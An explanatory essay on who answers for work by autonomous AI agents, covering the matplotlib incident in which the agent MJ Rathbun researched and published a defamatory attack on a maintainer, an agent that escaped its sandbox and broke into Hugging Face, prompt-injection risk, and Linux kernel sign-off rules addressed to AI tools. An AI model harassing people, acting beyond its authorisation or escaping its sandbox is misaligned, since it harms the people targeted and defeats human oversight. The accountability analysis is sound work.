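# Who attests to and answers for contributions made entirely by AI agents

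## What attestation, identity and responsibility mean for work done by an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents now write computer code, report bugs, place orders and draft research papers, some without anyone checking each step. This kind of work used to be done by a person who could explain it and had something to lose if it was bad. When an agent does the work alone, it may be unclear who has that role.

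Suppose a programmer tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source software, then goes to bed. Overnight, the agent finds a bug in a data-processing library, writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change that the project reviews before merging. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, asks why the fix ignores empty files. The agent replies three minutes later. The programmer, who has seen none of this, is the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that set it running and could stop it.

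Cases close to this one are common. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine whose open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) gives "find and fix bugs in open source projects" as an example of a prompt that is not obviously malicious but still does the community serious harm. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts have submitted more than 500. When Lamb comments on such work, the reply often arrives within minutes and looks like unedited AI text. Lamb (2026) had already made this complaint in October, in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*.

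### Five questions about one bug fix

"Who is responsible for this?" sounds like a single question. The overnight bug fix raises at least five, and they can have different answers.

Identity is the question of which agent acted, and it is not obvious what to count as one agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent (the model plus its instructions, tools and credentials) and the workload (the particular copy running on a particular machine). One configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. Many organisations make little attempt to tell agents apart. The paper cites figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Even knowing exactly which program acted does not identify a person who can answer for the work. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points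 out that an observer can watch an anonymous actor in full detail and "still have no defendant".

Authorisation concerns who allowed the agent to act and what they allowed it to do. The programmer allowed the agent to fix bugs, but it is less clear whether that permission covered arguing with strangers under the programmer's name. The programmer's permission may not be enough anyway, because the project or platform where the agent acts has its own rules. DataFusion, for example, now asks that agents open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. American courts have faced the same problem in commerce. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had used customers' accounts. The district court rejected, at least for now, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to be on a platform.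 The court's injunction is on hold pending an appeal.

Attribution is the legal step of treating a program's act as the act of a particular person. If the law attributes the submission to the programmer, then the programmer offered that code to the project, even if asleep at the time. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 already allows "electronic agents" to form contracts, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and Baker McKenzie notes that courts have room to decide when that is so. The word also has other meanings that are easy to confuse with the legal one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent attribution" to mean finding the operator behind an observed act. Tracing an agent to a student's account in this way does not settle whether a court will treat the act as the student's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent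 Systems* (2026) uses "attribution" to mean causal responsibility.

An attestation is a statement by an identifiable party, on which others may rely, that something is true. Open-source contributors make one when they sign off a patch to certify that they have the right to submit it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sets a higher standard, requiring a claim that the other side can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". A cryptographic signature might meet that standard for some facts, such as which version of a model produced the patch, but it cannot show that a person understood the patch. In the example, no person attests to anything. The agent may well have written "I have tested this thoroughly" in the pull request, but nobody has broken their word if that is false.

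Code written by an agent can still be good. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents and a matched human baseline, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reverted 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for changes by people. But if no person vouches for a patch, even a good one, the project can't be sure where the code came from and has nobody to ask if it fails two years later.

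Responsibility is the duty to explain and repair, and liability is the legal duty to pay. If an agent's fix corrupts a company's data, the maintainer will probably do the repairs, because the maintainer is available and knows the code. The company will look for someone to hold liable. Agents can also do harm that has little to do with code quality. In February 2026, one attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library.

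### From autocomplete to unsupervised deployment

How hard these questions are depends on how much a person did. At one end a programmer accepts or rejects an AI tool's suggestions line by line, and nobody doubts whose work it is. For the territory beyond that, Feng and colleagues proposed a scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), with five levels that take their names from the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a short version:

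- The "operator" directs all of the agent's actions. (The word here means a hands-on user, nearly the opposite of someone asleep in bed.)
- The "collaborator" plans and carries out the work together with the agent.
- The "consultant" supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
- The "approver" steps in only to give a green light in specified risky situations.
- The "observer" can monitor the agent and nothing more.

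The scale describes how a system divides the work, but users do not always do their share. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem at the approver level. Something similar happens with ordinary chatbots. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) describes contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chat session and paste back whatever comes out. They carry out each step themselves without using any judgement. Lamb uses the phrase "meat proxy" for this.

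A contribution counts as made entirely by an AI agent when no person has read it and judged it fit before it goes out. It seems wrong to draw the line at who pressed the button, because a person can set the goal or click "submit" without judging the work. By this definition, the overnight fix and the pasted patch were both made entirely by an agent. A patch can fall outside the definition even if an agent typed every character, provided that a person then read it, tested it and could defend it. Unsupervised deployment, meaning running an agent whose outward acts take effect without a person reviewing them first, produces entirely agent-made work in bulk.

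Unfortunately, outsiders cannot see how much a person was involved in a contribution. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026) describes facing three DataFusion pull requests for the same problem on one day, all of them agent output, and having to work out whether any person had checked them. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests SwiftTerm receives involve AI "in some capacity", which could mean anything from minor help to work done entirely by an agent.

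Review by the receiving project does not reliably make up for what the operator skipped. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories. Among agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, agents alone reviewed 57.63%, people and agents together 34.29%, and people alone 8.08%. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written work were instructions steering an agent. These records miss maintainers who read code without commenting, so they probably understate human attention. Still, Lamb increasingly sees maintainers approve changes seemingly because a coding agent approved them. A patch approved that way can go from prompt to published software without anyone reading it.

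### Who might answer

At least five parties had a hand in the night's work, or would have one in letting it through.

- The operator chose the task, gave the agent its access and could have stopped it. Baker McKenzie expects courts and regulators to look generally to the people and companies behind an agent, and the operator stands closest.
- The model developer trained the model that the agent runs on. If it also hosts the model, it can see which account made each call, but not what the agent did with the answers.
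- The maker of the agent software decided which tools the agent can use and when it pauses to ask permission. This may be the same company as the model developer.
- The hosting platform, such as GitHub, provides the account and can suspend it.
- The maintainer who merges the work makes it part of something that other people depend on. Maintainers did nothing to set the agent running, yet much of the checking falls to them: *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code by people.

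*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes dividing the duties, starting from the need to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Model developers would supply verifiable facts about the model, agent developers would build credentials that record who authorised the agent, and deployers would keep those credentials current.

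The relevant knowledge is currently scattered. Chocron and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that escaped its sandbox during an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. Both were large organisations with security staff, which a volunteer maintainer does not have.

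### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

The obvious sixth candidate is the agent itself. The law has long had rules for agents who act on behalf of principals, but they apply only between persons, who must be able to hold rights and owe duties. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, under which software can be neither principal nor agent. The Restatement treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and puts animals in the same category.

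The Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present", and Powell argues that autonomous systems should now count as persons. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues instead that AI agents "are fundamentally software", and that engineers should restrain them through training and the interfaces they use rather than through the incentives and penalties that the law applies to human agents.

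The practical difficulty is penalizing an agent. AI agents "cannot pay fines or damages, and they cannot appear in court", according to *Agentic AI Part II*, a blog post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Any money an agent spends belongs to somebody else. Deleting an agent as punishment would achieve little, since the operator can start an identical copy.

Some American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, excludes artificial intelligence, software programs and any type of machine from the definition of "person". Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, considers such laws premature and too categorical, but he reports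 that one motive for them is to keep companies from shifting liability onto their software.

By contrast, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, propose a supervised 30-month trial of an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage and that could own property and be sued in its own name. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the work with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require an applicant to name a contact person, prove that the new company has adequate capital, accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts and be able to terminate the agent. These requirements are a fair list of what an agent lacks today. According to Spotlight Delaware, the legislature will not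 consider the bill until 2027.

Even under this plan, the plaintiff would be suing a company funded by someone else. The owner would not be liable for the company's debts unless they had underfunded it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca argues that any such scheme has a weakness, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create and an owner could split one activity among many thinly funded ones. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also favours a corporate wrapper, an "A-corp", but emphasises tracing. Each action would carry a cryptographic signature that leads back to the company and its human principal. Under either scheme, someone other than the agent has to supply the money and bear the loss.

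### Four questions for any arrangement

Any rule a project, platform or legislature adopts therefore has to work on people and their organisations. Four questions help judge how well it does so.

1. What must a person do before the agent acts? It might be nothing, or adding a line of text, or reading the whole patch, or depositing money. If the agent can complete the step by itself, the rule asks nothing of the person.
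2. Can anyone find that person afterwards? An account name may lead to a legal name or to a throwaway email address. Chocron and colleagues think that existing investigative methods are good enough for individual incidents, but far too slow for the number that agents could generate.
3. What can they lose? Walking away from a week-old account costs nothing. A contributor of ten years' standing has a reputation in the project, and a company has assets that a court can reach.
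4. Does the arrangement reach someone who does not want to comply? Lamb believes that most of the people behind DataFusion's flood of pull requests mean well, and for them a clear rule may be enough. Others will tick any box they meet, or run a model on their own hardware, where there are no vendor logs for Chocron and colleagues' tracing method to search.

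## The matplotlib incident of February 2026

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he closed its pull request. Matplotlib is a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of four posts on the case, that a surge of poor code from coding agents had led the project to require a human in the loop for new code. That person must be able to show that they understand the change.

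### From a rejected patch to a public attack

Shambaugh had found a small way to speed up matplotlib by replacing one array function with a faster equivalent. He wrote it up as a "good first issue", a task that a project sets aside for newcomers, rather than making the change himself. He says in the second post that the write-up and benchmarks took longer than the fix would have, but the aim was to let a beginner learn and perhaps join the community.

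On 10 February 2026, MJ Rathbun took the task. Longterm Wiki dates its GitHub account, "crabby-rathbun", to 31 January, ten days earlier. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, the agent first swapped the function mechanically in all 52 places it occurred, across 20 files. The project's automated checks failed almost immediately because the two functions handle arrays of different shapes differently. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files. The opening text of the pull request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, gives speed gains of 24% and 36% and credits the benchmarks in Shambaugh's issue.

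Shambaugh closed the pull request, noting that the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for human contributors. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), another post on the agent's blog, lists what the agent did next. It searched GitHub for Shambaugh's past work and found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had merged. It accused him of hypocrisy because one of these, a 25% speedup, had been merged while "my 36% speedup" had not. The 36% was Shambaugh's own benchmark figure. The agent then wrote an attack of about 1,100 words, published it on its website and linked to it from the closed pull request. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying comment, which included "Judge the code, not the coder."

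The attack accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". It used personal information from around the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised in the pull request thread and in a new post, but the attack stayed online. According to Shambaugh in Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*, the agent also went on submitting code to other projects.

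The maintainers eventually decided that the speedup was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth merging, whoever had submitted it. Their decision did little to help Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

### What the operator reported

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, and called the project "a kind of social experiment". Shambaugh's fourth post reproduces much of their account.

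The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer. Axios (2026) reports that OpenClaw gets full shell access to the user's machine, so it can run commands, read and write files, and use the browser and email inbox. This agent's operator kept it away from their own data by installing it on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) and giving it its own accounts. They also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

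The operator had the agent set up scheduled tasks to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, change code, open pull requests and respond to issues. The agent also kept a blog so the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent mentioned a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went out. When the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional".

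If this account is true, the agent was bringing comments to a person, and the person told it to stop. That person could have checked the agent throughout by reading a few messages a day.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in text files, which *Agents Unleashed* notes both the user and the agent can edit. One of these files, SOUL.md, holds the rules that govern the agent's behaviour. MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions, be resourceful, champion free speech, not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and use brevity, humour and well-placed swearing. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it was instructed not to be an asshole and not to leak private material, with everything else "fair game".

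The file was a character sketch in plain English, and nothing in it told the agent to harm anyone. Shambaugh found no conventional jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training, such as layered role-play or strings of strange characters. A provider that screened instructions for malicious intent would probably have let the file through.

### Who wrote the attack?

Shambaugh considers three explanations and puts odds on each.

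- **Autonomous operation, 75%.** The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering, reading or approving it. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling, and there was little reason to expect the story to go viral.
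- **Direction by the operator, 20%.** The operator could have sent the agent instructions at any point in those 59 hours, and may have invented the SOUL.md file. They waited six days to come forward, stayed anonymous and gave a half-hearted apology. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, which suggests a profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely behind it.
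- **A human posing as an AI, 5%.** No attack of this type had happened before. Shambaugh also cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The 59-hour stretch is strong evidence against the third explanation, because people have to sleep. It helps much less in distinguishing the first two, because one short message from the operator would have been enough to start the attack and would have left no trace on GitHub. Willison similarly says that the attack looks like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but that it is also trivial to prompt an agent into such things while staying in full control.

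The remaining evidence is mostly the operator's word and some inferences about motive. The agent's blog carried a copy of SOUL.md that matched the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the two copies are not independent. The 75% figure seems a reasonable guess. Logs from the virtual machine or the model providers might settle the matter, but Shambaugh had only the activity on GitHub.

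Even within the 75%, it is unclear who made the instructions so combative. The operator may have written them, since "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like human mistakes. But the agent may have written some of them, because OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator says they don't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared. Shambaugh suspects both contributed.

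A stranger could also have steered the agent, a possibility Shambaugh does not list. Text that an agent reads on the internet can contain hidden instructions, and Axios reports that such attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 70% of the time in one security test. The operator says the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, where it would have read a lot of text from strangers. Shambaugh's posts give no sign of such an attack, but it would be hard to rule out without the logs.

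### What the answer changes about blame

If the operator ordered the attack, they deserve roughly the blame they would if they had typed it themselves. If the agent did it unprompted, the operator's fault is carelessness, because they gave it a public blog, let it run on belligerent instructions and told it not to ask before replying. Most people would judge ordering the attack more harshly. The law also often treats intent and carelessness differently, though how defamation law applies to an agent's words is a separate problem. The remedies differ too, because holding every post for approval could have stopped a careless operator's agent, but a malicious operator would just approve the post.

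Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario doesn't matter, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. One commenter under Shambaugh's second post objects that it matters a lot, since blurring the distinction lets people pass off deliberate acts as innocent errors. I expect that excuse to become common, because an anonymous operator can say "the agent did it" and nobody can question them.

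The operator, however, bears some of the blame under all three explanations of who wrote the attack. By their own account, they heard about the bad reaction from the agent itself. From then on, they were responsible for leaving the attack up and the agent running, because they could post to the blog and stop the agent.

The agent's account later posted a kind of defence in a GitHub comment, which Shambaugh quotes in the third post. The account asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can do much more, such as withholding the blog's password, asking to see drafts or switching off the machine. Shambaugh advises against giving much weight to the comment, which also describes the agent as having deployed itself.

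### Where the trail to a person ended

An accountable person could have been identified at several points, starting with the installation of the software. Anyone can download OpenClaw and run it on their own machine. Shambaugh writes that by the time of the attack, such software was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no central actor could shut the agents down.

The model providers were better placed to identify the operator, because a company that sells access to a model normally has an account and a means of payment on file. But Shambaugh had no way to know which company to ask, and because the operator kept switching providers, each would have seen only part of the agent's activity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the underlying model as unknown.

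GitHub hosted the agent's account, the pull request and the website that carried the attack. It has terms for machine accounts, but nothing on the agent's public profile led to a person. The agent's website did say that it was an OpenClaw agent, which is how Shambaugh knew to apply the rule about human contributors. But this disclosure did not reveal who was behind the agent, so in the third post Shambaugh had to ask everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

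Moltbook came closest to asking users to identify an agent's owner. Its homepage, which Willison reproduces, lists three steps for joining: the user sends the agent a page of instructions, the agent signs up and returns a claim link, and the user posts a tweet "to verify ownership". The tweet links the agent to a social media account, which may be as anonymous as the agent. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, said in early February that he wanted to build a "central AI identity" on the site, according to Axios, but that would not by itself name the operator.

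The operator's use of separate accounts and an isolated machine made all of this harder, because it removed most of the ordinary traces that connect a program with its user. These precautions are sensible security for anyone running software that might leak their files.

When Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, he proposed a way for them to prove they ran the agent while staying anonymous. They would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A check like this shows that somebody controls an agent without showing who they are. It is useful for finding out what went wrong, but it doesn't give an injured person anyone to hold to account.

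### Consequences by late 2026

The agent ran for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub's staff to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and demographics but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He did not publicly name the operator.

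As of late 2026, nobody appears to have sued the operator, and neither GitHub nor any other platform appears to have imposed a penalty. The AI Incident Database entry mentions no such action and describes the operator as unidentified. Shambaugh's restraint may be part of the reason, since he had the strongest motive to pursue the matter. The number of similar cases is also unclear. In November, Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, and cited this one.

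The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that contained invented quotations from Shambaugh, which a reporter had produced with AI. Ars Technica retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments from readers who knew whom to blame. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working. For agents, he wants rules on identification, operator liability and tracing ownership, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

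## The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and thousands of people contribute to it by emailing patches to its maintainers. Since 2004, the maintainers have asked everyone who contributes code to sign a short certificate about where it came from, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Many other open-source projects have copied the certificate. Its drafters had human programmers in mind, and it doesn't fit work by AI agents well.

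### Where the certificate came from

In March 2003 the SCO Group, a company that claimed to own the rights to the Unix operating system, sued IBM for a billion dollars, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. Kernel developers were confident that their code was legitimate, but showing where a given piece had come from could mean searching through years of email. In May 2004 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decision on what goes into it, proposed that contributors certify the origin of each patch when they send it. SCO never proved its claims, and the parties settled in 2021.

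Contributors certify a patch by ending its description with a sign-off, a line containing "Signed-off-by", their name and their email address. The sign-off means that at least one of the first three clauses below is true and that the signer accepts the fourth.

- **(a)** The signer created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence indicated in the file.
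- **(b)** The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence. That licence gives the signer the right to submit the work with modifications, "whether created in whole or in part by me".
- **(c)** Some other person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the contribution directly to the signer, who has not modified it.
- **(d)** The signer understands that the contribution is public, and that the project will keep a record of it indefinitely, including the signer's personal information.

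Clause (c) lets sign-offs form a chain. Most patches pass through at least one maintainer on the way to Torvalds, and each person who handles a patch adds a sign-off below the last. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted a small change to the kernel's documentation with two sign-offs. Christian Brauner wrote the change and signed first, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, signed second. Corbet's sign-off would normally come under (c), but because Corbet had shortened the description, a strict reader might put it under (b). If someone else later claimed to own the text, it could be traced back through Corbet to Brauner.

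The sign-off rule only works if the names lead to people. The kernel's guide to submitting patches requires "a known identity" and doesn't allow anonymous contributions. Until 2023 it required a real name, but a pseudonym that other developers recognise is now acceptable. Nobody checks identity documents, and standard tools can add the sign-off automatically from whatever name and address the user has entered in the settings. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota exploited this by sending the kernel deliberately flawed patches under invented names. MJ Rathbun, the agent in the matplotlib incident, had a name, a website and an account, and could have typed a sign-off that looked like anyone else's.

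### Three patches and the four clauses

Suppose three patches fix the same bug in a network driver. For the first, a programmer uses an AI model to find the bug and then writes the fix by hand, so clause (a) applies. It would still apply if the model had written one function and the programmer the rest, because the clause only requires the signer to have created part of the contribution. But the signer must have the right to submit all of it, including the model's function.

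For the second patch, an agent writes the whole fix, and the programmer reads every line, tests it and sends it unchanged. Clause (c) does not apply because the agent is not a person and has certified nothing. Clause (b) covers the existing kernel code around the fix, which already has a suitable licence, but it seems to assume that the signer made at least some of the modifications. Clause (a) fits only if choosing the task, instructing the agent and approving the result count as creating the fix "in part". The DCO does not define "created", so this reading is possible, but generous. Clause (a) would fit better if the programmer had rewritten a few lines, even unnecessarily.

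No clause fits the third patch, which the agent makes and sends alone, overnight. No person is the "me" in (a) and (b), (c) fails as before, and nobody has agreed to (d). The agent may type its operator's name, but the operator has still certified nothing. (Whether the operator could be legally bound by that sign-off depends on the law on electronic agents.) A maintainer who likes the patch can't pass it on under (c), because no person certified it first. The maintainer would have to adopt the patch and check it as if it were their own, as in the second case, but with the maintainer doing the operator's job.

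### What the kernel tells agents and their users

The kernel's developers reached roughly this position at their 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that they agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated patches were not welcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. He then posted a short document (Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*), and Corbet said he would apply it "if nobody screams". Nobody objected, and the document shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

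The result, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, says that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the DCO. It gives the human submitter four duties:

1. review all AI-generated code;
2. make sure that it complies with the licensing requirements;
3. add their own sign-off to certify the DCO;
4. take full responsibility for the contribution.

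In practice, these duties settle whether the second patch can be signed. The document requires a person who has reviewed an agent's code to sign for it, so the kernel project evidently accepts the generous reading of (a) or doesn't much care which clause applies. The document does not separately ban the purely machine-generated patches that the summit objected to, but submitting a patch that nobody has read violates the first duty.

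A later version of the Linux kernel documentation adds a procedure for assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant must read the full process documents, try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, and build and test it. It must also state what it could not do, because unverified reports waste maintainers' time. It then commits the fix without a sign-off and leaves the result for a person to review. The assistant "must never send anything itself".

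This last instruction, addressed to the AI software itself, is the kernel's most direct rule against unsupervised deployment. The kernel's README file likewise has a passage for large language models, beginning "If you are an LLM", with an instruction to read the rules before contributing. An agent that reads and follows the rules would stop before sending the third patch. But an operator can tell an agent to ignore them, and an agent working from a single file may never see them. Patches reach the kernel by email, which does not show whether a person sent them.

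### What a sign-off does not show

None of the DCO's four clauses mentions reading, testing or understanding the code. Someone who owns the rights to a patch and signs it unread has therefore certified nothing false. If the code is AI-generated, they have broken the kernel's separate requirement to review it, but their sign-off looks the same as one on reviewed code.

The kernel uses a separate line, "Reviewed-by", to record that someone has done a technical review of a patch and thinks it is ready to include. Brauner's documentation change had three of these lines between its two sign-offs. Reviewers normally add the line to other people's work. There is no equivalent for an operator who has reviewed an agent's patch, although whether that review happened is what a maintainer most needs to know.

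Some developers have tried to make the sign-off mean this too. Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that Steve Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. Al Viro wanted somebody behind every patch who could "handle active questioning". Levin argued that the person behind a patch was responsible for it because "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". This discussion took place in the summer of 2025, about six months before MJ Rathbun opened its pull request.

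Levin had used a language model to generate a patch, and the maintainer who accepted it was surprised when Levin described this in a talk that June. The maintainer could not have known from the sign-off, which reveals little about how a patch was made. There is no suggestion that Levin had neglected to check the code.

A genuine sign-off therefore proves that a named person accepted responsibility for the patch, but not that they read it. Reviewers have to judge that in other ways, mostly from how the person answers questions during review. Those answers are becoming weaker evidence because contributors can pass the questions to the tool that wrote the patch. David Hildenbrand worried about this in 2025, and it is now a familiar complaint in other projects.

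### QEMU's stricter reading

The QEMU project, which develops an open-source program that emulates computer hardware, also uses the DCO but reached the opposite conclusion. In mid-2025 it adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to include AI-generated content. It reasoned that the DCO requires contributors to understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and that the status of a model's output is unsettled. Models are trained on large amounts of code, some of it under restrictive licences. According to the policy, it was unclear how anyone could satisfy clauses (b) or (c) for such output, and the project was unwilling to take the legal risk. On this reading, the second patch fails as well as the third, and so does the first if it contains any of the model's code.

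In reply, kernel developer Kees Cook called a ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown, another kernel developer, expected people to use the tools whatever the policy was, and preferred to encourage them to be honest about it. Levin answered that this is what the sign-off is for, since contributors must be sure they are on solid ground before they sign. Levin also pointed to Linux Foundation guidance that developers should check that a tool's terms do not restrict its output and that the output contains no existing copyrighted material.

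The first two replies are about whether a ban would work and don't address QEMU's legal point. Levin does address it, but Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know whether anyone had met such vague conditions, and Corbet noted that submitters probably can't judge any better. Nobody can compare a patch with everything a model learned from. The DCO's wording makes this worse. Under clause (b), the signer vouches for the earlier work's licence only "to the best of my knowledge", but under (a) they state without qualification that they have the right to submit. Someone who signs off a wholly AI-written patch is relying on (a), so they make the unqualified claim about the kind of code whose origins they know least about.

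QEMU seems right that the certificate requires signers to attest to more than they can know. But human contributors also sometimes copy code without permission, and projects accept that risk because they can hold someone to the promise. The kernel project accepts the same risk with AI-generated code for the same reason. QEMU's ban was in force in August 2025, when Corbet described it. The policy allowed for change as the law became clearer, and it is uncertain whether the ban still stands in December 2026.

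### If nobody owns the code

Developers have two worries about copyright in AI-generated code. The first is that a model may reproduce someone's protected code, in which case the signer has no right to submit it, clause (a) is false, and the kernel could face another lawsuit like SCO's. The second is that code made purely by a machine has no copyright at all. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. Under the Copyright Office's guidance, people can claim protection only for their own contributions to a work that includes AI-generated material.

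Ownerless code removes one obstacle to satisfying clause (a), because nobody's permission is needed to submit it. But the signer of the third patch, or of a second patch sent unchanged, may be licensing code that no one can license, because the kernel's licence, GPL-2.0, depends on copyright. The licence lets anyone use and change the code on condition that they share the source of any version they distribute. Someone who copies a function that nobody owns does not need the licence and can ignore that condition.

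The lack of an owner hardly matters for small fixes. People have always signed off spelling corrections, which nobody could own either. It would matter more if agents wrote whole drivers, because a company could copy one and keep its improvements private.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) goes much further, arguing that if the kernel stops labelling AI-generated code, nobody will be able to tell which parts have human authors, so the GPL will become unenforceable for Linux in the United States. This seems overstated. The Copyright Office procedure that the post quotes is for people applying to register a copyright, and the developers behind three decades of human-written kernel code have not lost their copyrights. The kernel's labels also never showed which lines a model had written. Dropping them could still make disputes about recent code harder to resolve, and in 2025 Laurent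 Pinchart wanted formal labels partly to help trace copyright problems.

### The rise and fall of the disclosure tag

The labels were disclosure tags, lines in a patch's description disclosing that an AI tool had helped. Someone who adds such a tag certifies nothing about rights or review. In 2025 David Alan Gilbert proposed "Generated-by", and Levin used "Co-developed-by", which normally names a human co-author. The kernel settled on "Assisted-by". Cook thought a tag would help if the project ever needed to find every patch from a particular tool, and Rostedt thought it could reveal patterns in the bugs a tool introduced. Torvalds, however, wrote in a November 2025 message that the rule should not "treat AI as anything special at all" (quoted in Brown, 2027, *Zack's Kernel News*).

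The first version of the tag named both the agent and the model, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". In July 2026 Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little or no useful information.

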